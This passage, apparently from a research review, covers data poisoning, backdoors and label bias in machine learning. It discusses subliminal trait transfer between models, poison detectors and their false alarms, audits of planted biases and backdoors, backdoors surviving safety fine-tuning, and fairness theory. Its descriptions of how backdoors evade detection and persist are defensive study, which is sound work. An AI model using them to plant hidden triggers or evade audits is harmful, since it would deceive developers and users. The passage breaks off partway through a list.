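In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one language model to another through data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for an animal, such as owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any response that contained anything else, then trained a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. After this training, the student named owls as its favourite animal more often.

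A reviewer would probably find nothing objectionable in a list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues tried several ways to identify the trait from the teacher model's output, including review by another language model, and none worked. An attacker might exploit the effect, but it could also occur by accident, because developers increasingly train models on text written by other models.

Later work suggests the effect is fragile. It generally requires the teacher and student to start as the same model, and it disappears if someone shuffles the numbers or paraphrases the text. Hadley and Gultepe think this is because the link between owls and particular numbers is an accident of the model's parameters, so only a student whose parameters share that accident can pick it up.

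To test this, the researchers added the same random noise to the parameters of teacher and student. If the link was based on meaning, as when cats are linked to the number nine because they are said to have nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The researchers don't regard this as proof that accidental links are the only cause.

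The trait that increases most in a student model isn't always the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher with a preference for emerald could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. They ran 900 comparisons across different traits, models and kinds of data, always with a teacher and student that started as the same model. In 75.3% of them, another trait increased more than the teacher's. A developer who tested the student only for the teacher's trait could therefore underestimate what had changed.

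Recording where the data came from is more useful here than reading it, because a developer who knows which model wrote each document can avoid training a copy of that model on it. Paraphrasing the documents may also remove the signal, even if no one has detected it. Both remedies rely on the fragility of this particular effect, which other hidden poison may not share.

It may be possible to detect the signal directly. Hadley and Gultepe found that the gradients of some of the number lists correlated with the teacher's hidden preference when they had created that preference by altering the teacher's internal activations. However, they knew which preference to look for, and a developer with a suspicious dataset would not.

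### 250 poisoned documents in 100 million

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. This is better than most of the detectors above managed with far more common poison. The expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 247.5 | 2.5 |
| Clean documents | about 1 million | about 99 million |

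If the developer deletes everything the detector flagged, two or three poisoned documents remain. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 were too few to create a backdoor, so the filter would probably have prevented this backdoor, though it would also have removed 1% of the data. To get 250 poisoned documents past the filter, an attacker would have to plant about 25,000.

A weaker filter might leave enough poisoned documents to create a backdoor. The best method in Furukawa and Oprea's test had a detection rate of 38.8%, which would leave 153 of the 250 documents.

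The filter that protects the model can't be used to show that anyone attacked it, because only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. A random sample of 1,000 flagged documents would have a 78% chance of containing no poison. Reading all the flagged documents at one a minute would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the poison.

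Counting the flags doesn't help either. The detector would flag 1,000,000 documents on average with no poison in the data and 1,000,245 with the 250 poisoned documents, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 1,000 in either direction. TraceGuard has the same problem in practice. When Li and colleagues ran it on collections with no poison, it removed between 5% and 20% of the examples.

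For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 2.5 per million. A second detector could help, but only if it makes different mistakes. Two independent detectors with these rates would both flag about 10,000 clean documents and still find 98% of the poisoned documents. But two detectors that both look for unusual text will often flag the same clean documents. A developer who only wants to protect the model could instead use some training methods, covered in a later section, that limit the damage without detecting the poisoned documents.

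### How filtering changes who and what the data represents

Losing a random 1% of a large dataset does little harm, but detectors' false positives aren't random. Most detectors flag whatever is unusual, and genuine text from a small group can be unusual simply because there is little of it.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 clean documents, 2,000 of them in a minority dialect, and an outlier filter removes the 5,000 furthest from the centre. The 98,000 documents not in the dialect largely determine where the centre is. If 1,000 of the removed documents are in the dialect, the false alarm rate is 50% for the dialect and 4.1% for everything else. The dialect's share of the data falls from 2% to 1.05%, a representation ratio of 0.53, although the overall false alarm rate is only 5%.

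On clean data, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples in each single-source collection, but 20% of those in a collection that mixed several sources. Li and colleagues warn that removing more data from some sources than others could change the make-up of what remains, and that the removal of an example doesn't prove that its contributor acted maliciously.

Ordinary web filters can remove a larger share of genuine documents than of poisoned ones. FineWeb's filters kept 13.0% of Poison Fountain's prose, most of which imitates technical documentation, but only 0.3% of the real technical documentation collected for *Anti-AI in the Wild* from seven open-source projects. If a developer started with 1,000 documents of each kind, 130 poisoned documents and three genuine ones would remain. The filtered data would contain less poison, but almost all the remaining technical documentation would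 be poisoned. C4's filters kept a little over half of each kind.

These filters respond to format. The researchers also built pages of meaningless text, and FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of them when the paragraphs ended in full stops but only 16.4% when they didn't. Such a rule is likely to remove writing that often omits full stops, such as poems and chat messages, while anyone who wants to get a page past the filters can add full stops.

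A stricter threshold removes more poison, but it also removes more of the rare genuine text. Measuring the false alarm rate separately for each dialect, subject and source would at least show which genuine text is wrongly flagged most often. Before deleting flagged documents from groups that already have little text in the dataset, a developer could check them against a second source of evidence.

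Provenance can supply evidence of poisoning without penalising unusual writing. *Anti-AI in the Wild* searched Common Crawl for the output of poisoning tools and crawler traps, starting from web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. It found 564 distinct documents at three of those addresses, and a developer could block all three without assessing the text. However, this method relies on disclosure, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden won't post the address.

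## Audits of models after training

Dataset checks miss some contamination, and many organisations use models whose training data they have never seen. They can still audit the finished model. Some audits require the training data and the model's internal numbers, while others need only the model's answers and sometimes those of the base model (the version before fine-tuning).

Some faults are also easier to detect than others. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. Such a bias affects many answers, whereas a tester sees a backdoor only by happening to use its trigger.

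### Influence functions

An auditor with the training data can try to trace an error to the examples that caused it. The direct way is to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears, but this takes a new training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

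For a training example *j* and a test example *k*, the formula is

influence of *j* on *k* = −∇*L*(*k*) · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*j*)

*L* is the model's error on an example, and ∇*L* is the gradient of that error. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves around the current parameters. Multiplying the gradient for example *j* by the inverse of *H* gives an estimate of how far the parameters would move if *j* were given slightly more weight.

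Suppose a model has a single parameter, with a gradient of 2 for the test example and −3 for the training example, and a curvature of 6. The influence of the training example on the test example is −2 × (−3) / 6 = 1. A positive score means that learning from the training example increases the error on the test example, and a negative score means that it reduces the error.

### Wrong labels in digits and X-rays

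In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (2026), Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli tested whether the most harmful training examples are the mislabelled ones. They took fours and nines from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, relabelled 20% of the nines as fours, and trained a small model to tell the two apart. They then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images the model got wrong.

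Flagging every image with an average influence above 0.5 caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and wrongly flagged 0.40% of the correct ones. The data had about 1,190 wrong labels among 11,791 images, so a reviewer would see more than 1,000 wrong labels and about 42 correct ones. But the researchers knew which labels were wrong when they compared thresholds, and a developer would have to choose a threshold without that information.

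The method worked much less well on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset. The researchers relabelled 20% of the images that showed fluid around the lungs as not showing it. Their model had 11 million parameters, which would have given the full Hessian about 121 trillion entries, so they calculated it only for the last layer. Wrong labels still tended to score higher, but their scores overlapped far more with those of correct labels. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. That is weak evidence, because if a fifth of all the training images had wrong labels, a random ten would include three or more about a third of the time.

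The method also depends on trusted test labels, since it starts from the model's errors. Suppose a hospital takes its test labels from the same doctors who overlooked one group's need for care. A model that copies the doctors appears to be right. When the model correctly recognises a patient's need, the audit counts an error, and the accurate training labels that led to this prediction look harmful. To avoid this, the hospital would need independent reviewers to label the test cases.

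Jørgensen and colleagues also chose at random which nines to mislabel, so 80% of the nines still had correct labels that contradicted the errors. Consistently biased managers would leave far fewer contradictions in the data.

### Tracing what a language model learned

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on the pretraining of small language models. They trained one model on the full dataset and another on the same data minus every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which indicated that the removed sentences mattered. Then they checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set.

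For the models trained on the most text, the best result was 86%, for sentences like "There are few cars". For words like "himself", the best result was about 30%, although a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best results were 35% in one collection of text and 26% in another. In the second collection, about two thirds of the top ten sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two places. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame" for the wrong data.

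Backdoors are also hard to detect with influence functions, which estimate the effect of one example at a time. Removing one of 250 poisoned documents would probably change very little. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor on its own but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model learned from the clean examples which feature was the trigger. An auditor who judged each example separately could therefore underestimate their combined effect.

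Ranking training examples by influence can still narrow a search for poisoned data. *f-INE* (2025) describes a test on fine-tuning data with planted instructions that made a model more negative about Joe Biden. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for an earlier method and the 20% expected by chance.

### Localize-and-Detect

An auditor without the training data can compare the fine-tuned model with its base model. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, use this comparison to find poisoning tied to a whole task. One of their poisoned models, for example, mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its poems, without any trigger phrase. The auditor knows neither the affected task nor the planted content, and the method looks for them in two stages:

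1. Give both models prompts from 141 tasks and measure how much their probabilities for the next token differ. Keep the three tasks with the largest average difference.
2. Collect 90 answers per task from each model. Flag the fine-tuned model if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers to a task and in none of the base model's.

The second stage is necessary because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's probabilities. In the main test, the first stage rarely ranked the poisoned task first but usually ranked it in the top three.

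For that test, the researchers fine-tuned 108 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method named the correct task for 56 of them. The attack had worked on 53 copies, meaning that the planted content appeared in at least 60% of their answers. The method named the correct task for 45 of these, but for only 11 of the other 55. Detection and success match partly because the researchers used the same 60% threshold for both. The method also named the correct task for 61 of 108 copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba.

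The audit also flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" kept recurring in that model's summaries of dialogues. Such false alarms are easier to handle than those of a data filter, because the auditor gets one verdict per model instead of one per document, along with the phrase that caused it. A reviewer can quickly see that "make sure" is harmless.

The list of tasks has to include the poisoned one. When the researchers removed it, 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models passed as clean. Skipping the first stage and testing all 141 tasks wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. More varied fine-tuning data also hid the poison. The method identified eight of 12 poisoned models when the clean examples came from 20 tasks, but at most two when they came from 40 or 100. A shortlist of ten tasks brought the number back to eight. One attack evaded the second stage by spreading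 the planted content over five names.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model also can't reveal a bias that both share. If the model learned a stereotype in pretraining and fine-tuning left it unchanged, the two models' answers would look alike.

Access to the models' internals alone didn't improve the search. The first stage shortlisted the poisoned task for 73 of the 108 Llama models using probabilities, but for only 25 using one kind of internal activity and 29 using another. It shortlisted the task for all 108 when it compared their internal activity with that of clean models fine-tuned on the same task, but an auditor is unlikely to have such models.

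Scanners for ordinary backdoors have been unreliable in tests. Sun and colleagues ran one that tries to reconstruct a model's trigger. It flagged two of the four models that had a trigger but none of the 18 with task poisoning. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that another detector, which looks for unusual changes in a model's parameters, produced an extreme number of false alarms when its calibration data differed from the data in use.

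### Planted clinical biases

Bias is harder to search for than a repeated phrase, because each biased answer can look like a reasonable judgement. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in medical models and tested whether an automated auditor could identify them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to favour low doses for Asian patients, a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, or aggressive treatment for young patients.

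The audit covered 163 models that had learned their bias well: 61 for race, 59 for gender and 43 for age. The race and age models gave the biased answer to at least 60% of test questions about the target group and at most 30% of matching questions about other patients.

The auditor was another language model, Gemma 4 31B. The researchers told it that the medical model might or might not be biased and showed it ten sample answers, three of them from cases where the bias applied. It could then question the medical model for up to 15 turns. A third model scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5 against the true bias, and the researchers averaged the scores from three audits of each model.

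Race bias was the easiest to identify and age bias the hardest. The scores closely followed how often the bias appeared in the models' written reasoning. When models with a race bias chose a biased answer, their reasoning drew on the patient's race 79% of the time, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age. Someone reading the models' explanations would therefore miss most of the age bias.

The researchers also gave the auditor three tools for examining the model's internals. All three raised the auditor's scores on race bias, but one that steers the model towards honesty lowered its scores on age bias by 0.21 points on average. In one case, the steered model mentioned lithium, which the patient wasn't taking. The auditor then investigated a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the patient's age. It scored 1, compared with 3.11 without the tool.

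An auditor who suspected that age mattered could have asked the same questions about older patients and, given how the researchers selected the models, would have seen the rate of biased answers fall by at least 30 percentage points. The hard part was thinking to test age, so testing a fixed list of characteristics may be more reliable than an open-ended investigation. This qualifies Banerjee and Aarne's point, because an evaluation finds a bias easily only if it includes the right comparison.

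Every model in the audit had a planted bias, so the scores don't measure how often the auditor would flag an unbiased model as biased. Biases that a model learns from ordinary records may also be weaker and harder to find than the planted ones.

### Retraining and removing data

Once an audit finds a fault, the developer can retrain the model on clean data, try to remove the bad data's influence from the existing model, or fine-tune it further. Retraining is the most thorough option, but *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that it isn't a gold standard if the developer has found only some of the bad data. When labels are biased, the developer often needs to choose a better label instead of deleting records, as with the hospital algorithm.

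Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies it to models that summarise text. The method uses influence functions and 1,000 clean documents to pick out suspicious training examples, then trains the model to increase its error on them.

Unlearning usually depends on finding most of the bad data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, existing methods quickly get worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of it. The test on handwritten digits found more than that share, but the top fifth of the *f-INE* ranking did not. Even a complete list may not be enough. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", describes tests in which existing methods often failed to remove the planted behaviour even though every example on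 the removal list was poisoned.

*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repair for developers who no longer have the training data. The developer uses a small set of similarly corrupted examples to estimate how the corruption changed the model's parameters, then subtracts that change. The method nearly eliminated backdoors and recovered much of the performance lost to wrong labels. But the developer has to know what kind of corruption to imitate, which is difficult when a backdoor's trigger is unknown.

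### What survives further fine-tuning

Further fine-tuning is cheaper than retraining and doesn't require a list of bad examples. It removed most of the mild commercial preferences in the comment study, but backdoors have often been harder to remove. In an early and widely cited 2024 study, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive several kinds of safety training. One kind, training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better.

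Newer experiments give mixed results. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) tests backdoors triggered by a particular person's voice. *Malice in Agentland* covers agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* poisons 0.1% of an agent's pretraining text, then trains the model on clean data in three stages.

| Experiment | Model | Backdoor success after clean training |
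|---|---|---|
| *You Are the Trigger* | Whisper, a speech recognition model | 0% to 2.3% |
| *You Are the Trigger* | A model that handles several kinds of input | 32.5%, down from 46.5% |
| *Malice in Agentland* | Agents, in two test environments | Above 90% in one, 100% in the other |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 4-billion-parameter agent, trigger found in ordinary use | 92.7% |
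| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | The same agent design, rare trigger | 10.5% |

The last two figures are not directly comparable with the others, because a success there means that the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts. In that experiment, the backdoor rarely worked straight after pretraining and appeared only after clean fine-tuning had trained the model to act as an agent. With the ordinary trigger, the backdoor's survival rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests throughout.

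More aggressive fine-tuning can remove a backdoor but damage the model. *When the World Lies* (2026) tests a model of a simulated environment that developers use to train a controller. After gentle fine-tuning of the poisoned model, the controller scored 952 normally and 17 when the trigger appeared. With a learning rate 30 times higher, the trigger no longer lowered the score, which was 648 normally and 670 with the trigger. But with an unpoisoned model, the same change cut the controller's normal score from 957 to 156.

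*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair for developers who don't know the trigger. The developer plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the original one disappears too. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. Some of the rest survived at least partly, and in other cases the old trigger began to set off the new behaviour.

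In the second step, the researchers trained the models simply to carry on with the user's task, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. They examined one repaired model more closely and found traces of the old trigger in its internal activity, even though its answers were normal.

The researchers could measure these repairs because they knew the original triggers. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run the same test, and normal answers after fine-tuning don't prove that the backdoor is gone.

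## What theory says can and cannot be detected

Even a perfect detector with unlimited data would miss some faults, because a sound process and a faulty one can produce exactly the same dataset. To tell them apart, an analyst needs either evidence from outside the dataset or an assumption about how the dataset was produced.

### One file, several possible histories

Suppose a company wants a model to predict which trainees will succeed, based on supervisors' records of whether past trainees did. In group A, supervisors recorded success for 50% of trainees, and these labels are known to be right. In group B, they recorded success for 30%. The true rate in group B may be 30%, or it may be 50% with supervisors recording 40% of the successes as failures (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3).

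The other columns in the file don't show whether the labels are right. Suppose half of group B hold a certificate, and supervisors recorded success for 48% of certificate holders and 12% of the others. If the labels are right, those are the true rates. If supervisors overlooked 40% of successes whether or not the trainee had a certificate, the true rates are 80% and 20%. Any given set of records is equally likely in both cases, so no statistic can distinguish them, even with more records from the same supervisors.

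The company needs a different model for each history. If it accepts anyone who is more likely than not to succeed, it should reject everyone in group B under the first history and accept the certificate holders under the second.

Missing records can also produce the same file. Suppose group B had 1,400 trainees and 700 succeeded, but 400 of the successful ones left for better jobs before anyone entered them in the file. The remaining 300 successes and 700 failures again give a recorded rate of 30%, but with no wrong labels. This is selection bias, where a person's chance of being in the data depends on their outcome.

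An outside measure can settle such a question, as diagnoses and blood tests did for the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Without an outside measure, the analyst has to rely on assumptions.

### Assuming that the groups are equally successful

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, assume that both groups have the same true success rate and that supervisors overlook group B's successes at random. They ask whether a developer with only the biased labels can still find the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the true labels.

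Suppose group A has 2,000 trainees and group B has 1,000. In group A, half the trainees hold the certificate. Of those who hold it, 80% succeed, compared with 20% of those who don't. The table compares three rules the model could learn.

| Rule | Errors according to the recorded labels | Errors if supervisors overlooked 40% of group B's successes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept certificate holders from group A only | 700 | 900 |
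| Accept certificate holders from both groups | 720 | 600 |
| Reject everyone | 1,300 | 1,500 |

Training only for accuracy selects the first rule, which has the fewest errors on the recorded labels. Blum and Stangl add an equal opportunity constraint, which requires the model to accept the same share of successful people from each group. The first rule accepts 80% of group A's successes and none of group B's, so it violates the constraint. The second rule accepts 80% of the recorded successes in each group. It is the better of the two remaining rules and also the best rule on the true labels.

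The constraint works because supervisors overlooked the same proportion of successes among certificate holders as among everyone else. That reduced the number of recorded successes in group B but not the share that came from certificate holders.

Blum and Stangl prove that the method also works when some of group B's records are missing at random, as long as group B isn't too large and success isn't too hard to predict. If group B is at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than 25% of the time, the constraint recovers that classifier unless supervisors overlooked every success. The proof assumes unlimited data and a best classifier that is equally accurate for both groups.

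Similar constraints can fail. Equalised odds also requires the model to accept the same share of unsuccessful people from each group. The second rule, which is the best one, accepts 20% of group A's recorded failures and 37% of group B's, so equalised odds would forbid it. Demographic parity, which requires the model to accept the same share of each group, allows the second rule in this example because wrong labels don't change who holds a certificate, although Blum and Stangl also call this constraint inadequate against label bias.

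Two faults can also cancel out in a group's success rate. In an example adapted from Blum and Stangl, 250 of a group's 1,000 members succeed. The dataset is missing 500 of the 750 people who failed, and supervisors recorded half of the successes as failures. The dataset therefore has 500 records, 125 of them marked as successes. The recorded success rate is 25%, which matches the true rate even though half of the successful people have the wrong label. A developer who compared the recorded rate with the true rate, or with another group's rate, would find nothing to correct.

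Equal success rates are easiest to believe when independent evidence supports them, as health surveys did for drug use in Oakland. In *Don't Throw It Away!*, Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) treat it as "self-evident" that students from different social groups have the same distribution of potential, even if their university grades differ. This assumption is reasonable for potential, but less so for readiness to start a degree at 18, which unequal schooling can affect. If historical bias has produced a real difference in preparation, a model that assumes equal preparation will make more errors, though a university may still have good reasons to admit less prepared students.

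The assumption that mistakes are random is often less plausible than the assumption that the groups are equal. If supervisors mainly overlooked women who had taken a career break, the share of recorded successes that the best rule accepts would change, and the proof would no longer apply. In the trainee example, wrongly assuming equality does little harm, because the second rule makes only 20 more errors than the first if the recorded labels are right. With other numbers, the harm could be much greater.

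### Assuming that labellers try to be accurate

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) instead assume that the labeller wants to be accurate but is biased against some group, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as that amount of bias allows. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

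If the fair labels would have equal success rates across groups, this assumption gives a simple relationship within each group:

true odds of success = recorded odds of success × *k*

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and *k* is the same for everyone in the group. If the company assumes that group B's true success rate is 50%, *k* is about 2.8, and the true rates are 72% for certificate holders and 28% for the others. In that case, supervisors would have overlooked about a third of the successes among certificate holders and more than half among the others.

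The correction changes how much each example counts in training and leaves the labels as they are. For a group that labellers treated unfairly, recorded successes count for more and recorded failures for less. The developer trains a model, checks whether it still favours one group, adjusts the weights and trains again. Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones, although some kinds of people will count for more than others. They note that changing the labels might be illegal, because it could amount to training on falsified data.

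They tested the method on handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A model trained on these labels was right 88.2% of the time, and their correction raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels. But they also gave the method the share of digits that should be twos, 10%. A company rarely has such a figure for the quality it wants to predict.

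The assumption fits examiners marking essays, or supervisors who try to judge people fairly but have unconscious prejudices. It doesn't fit a label that nobody intended as a measure of the quality in question, such as the medical costs that the hospital algorithm predicted.

### What the data can rule out

The trainee file now has four possible histories, and three of them have the same overall success rate.

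| History of group B's records | True success rate with certificate | True success rate without certificate | True success rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels are right | 48% | 12% | 30% |
| Supervisors overlooked 40% of successes at random | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Supervisors were as accurate as their bias allowed | 72% | 28% | 50% |
| Four in seven successful trainees are missing | 68% | 24% | 50% |

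Data can still rule out some accounts of how it was produced. If supervisors had overlooked 40% of all successes at random, no type of trainee in group B could have a recorded success rate above 60%. A large subgroup with a rate of 70% would disprove that account.

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, work out such tests for label bias and selection bias. They assume that a fair process would have produced data in which either the groups succeed equally often overall, or people with the same qualifications succeed equally often whatever their group. They also assume that the bias depends only on a person's group and true label.

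One of their invented datasets has 63 men and 37 women. The recorded success rates for people with a bachelor's degree, a master's degree and a doctorate are 0%, 75% and 100% for men, and 0%, 50% and 67% for women. If these figures are exact, the men's labels must be right. Overlooking some men's successes at random would have left failures among the men with doctorates, and inventing some would have left successes among those with bachelor's degrees. The men's true success rate is therefore 71%. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have a recorded success, so supervisors can have overlooked at most a third of women's successes, which means the women's true success rate is at most 41%.

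Label bias therefore can't explain this dataset if men and women are equally successful overall. But it fits the data perfectly if men and women with the same degree are equally successful. At every degree level the women's recorded success rate is two thirds of the men's, as it would be if supervisors had overlooked a third of women's successes. The analyst has to choose between these two ideas of fairness on grounds other than the dataset.

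Passing the test doesn't identify the true labels either. In a second invented dataset, recorded success rates are 56% for men and 44% for women. Label bias could explain the difference, but the true rate for both could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. Favier and colleagues concede that their tests require knowing the exact success rate for every combination of characteristics, which no real dataset provides, and that some of the conditions are unrealistically strict.

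Their most practical result is that correcting for label bias can make selection bias worse. In the earlier history, 400 successful trainees are missing from group B, and they were disproportionately certificate holders. A model that gave every trainee the correct probability would therefore predict an average of 46% for the group B trainees in the file and 50% for group A. A developer who forced these averages to match would push group B's predictions above their true values.

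This explains an earlier simulation by Wick and colleagues, in which models trained to treat groups equally on biased data did well against label bias but overshot when the bias came from selection. A model that checked for equal treatment on an unbiased, unlabeled sample did not overshoot. Favier and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own simulations, but one method that should have suited selection bias did worse than their theory predicted, and they could not explain why.

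### When biased selection favours the group it harmed

Selection can reverse the direction of a bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) considers decisions that determine which outcomes anyone observes. The police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only by searching them, and a company learns how well an applicant works only by hiring them.

Suppose half the pedestrians in a group look nervous and half look calm. Of the nervous ones, 40% carry contraband, compared with 10% of the calm ones. Officers can see who is nervous but don't record it. Unbiased officers search only people with at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband, so they search the nervous half. Officers who are heavily biased against the group search everyone. The rate a model learns depends on what its developer trains it to predict.

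| What the model predicts | Rate under unbiased officers | Rate under biased officers |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, trained only on people the officers searched | 40% | 25% |
| Whether officers search a person | 50% | 100% |
| Whether officers search a person and find contraband | 20% | 25% |

In the first row, greater bias makes the group look less suspicious, because the officers' unjustified searches add innocent people to the data. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In hiring, a manager with a higher standard for Black applicants hires only the most promising ones. Those employees perform well, so a model trained on employees' performance predicts higher performance for Black applicants.

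The other two rows fit the phrase "bias in, bias out." In the second row, the label is the officers' own decision, and in the third, the developer treats everyone the officers didn't search as if they had no contraband. The predictive policing model that Ensign and colleagues studied resembles the third row, because crimes that no officer was there to find never enter the records.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the effect with records of more than 350,000 searches from New York's stop-and-frisk programme between 2008 and 2013. They discarded some of the searches to simulate officers with different amounts of bias. As the simulated bias against Black pedestrians increased, the model ranked fewer of them in the riskier half when it predicted contraband among people searched, but more of them when it predicted either of the other two labels.

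Bias reversal requires that outcomes are available only for the people the decision-maker selected, that the decision-maker uses relevant information that isn't in the data, and that the bias consists of holding one group to a different standard. Outcomes must also be recorded honestly. If officers plant or ignore evidence, label bias returns. Even when all these conditions hold, the result compares more biased officers with less biased ones, so it doesn't show that the model's predictions are fair.

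For monitoring, this means a favourable record can be a warning sign. If the women a company hired outperform the men, managers may have set a higher standard for women. A real difference between male and female applicants could also produce the same record.

An organisation can reduce selection bias by changing how it makes decisions. Rateike and colleagues describe a university that gives every applicant some chance of admission. An analyst can then count an admitted student ten times if they had a 10% chance, to represent similar applicants the university rejected. Estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted students are unstable, so Rateike and colleagues also use the applications of rejected students, who have no grades. Neither step corrects bias in the grades themselves, so they still have to assume that groups have equal potential.

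### Backdoors and rare but legitimate patterns

Poisoned data presents a similar problem, because many legitimate features also appear in only a small share of the training data and strongly affect the model's answer. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this by pasting hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats. The labels stayed correct, but the trained model became more likely to predict "cat" for any picture that contained a hat.

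A training set might contain pictures of cats in hats because an attacker edited the hats in, or because people photographed their cats wearing hats. With careful editing, the pictures could be the same in both cases. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

Some triggers exist without an attacker. In the original ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model label the whole picture "tennis ball". In another dataset, antlers make models more likely to predict "deer".

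The detectors described earlier avoid this problem by making more assumptions. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples separate from clean ones inside the model. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones. An attacker can try to evade a detector by violating its assumptions, and the hats violate the assumption that triggers are small.

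Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder to violate without weakening the attack: that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be how strongly a model favours the recorded label on examples with some feature after training on *k* other examples that have it. The strength of the feature is then

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

which is the effect of one more example. A backdoor has to be strong, because a few poisoned examples must take the model from ignoring the trigger to obeying it. If some natural feature were stronger, that feature would itself make a better trigger, and a detector would have no reason to prefer the planted one.

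They tested this on eight backdoor attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset also used to test spectral signatures. For each attack, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of the data to estimate how each image affected the others. They then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores, or 20% in one case, and trained a new model. Its accuracy on images with the trigger was at least 83% in every test, up from as little as 11%, while its accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

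In one test, the assumption failed at first because 5% of the images were poisoned. A random half of the data already contained enough poison for the model to learn the trigger fully, so adding one more poisoned image had no effect and the measured strength was about zero. The researchers had to use smaller subsets of the data to see an effect.

The assumption also puts legitimate data at risk. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding a picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, so the breed counts as a strong feature under their definition. A detector that removes strong features could therefore remove the few examples of something the model needs to learn.

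Provenance can distinguish an attacker's hat pictures from a pet owner's, because they differ in who made them and why. But the hat problem is easier than label bias in one respect, because the developer can correct the model's behaviour without knowing where the pictures came from. A model that mistakes a dog in a hat for a cat is wrong whether or not anyone intended it. In the trainee file, by contrast, the right correction depends on which history is true.

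### Partition voting

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned examples without finding them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by making sure that each example can influence only one of many models:

1. Calculate a hash from each example's contents, and use it to assign the example to one of, say, 1,000 parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all 1,000 models and return the answer with the most votes.

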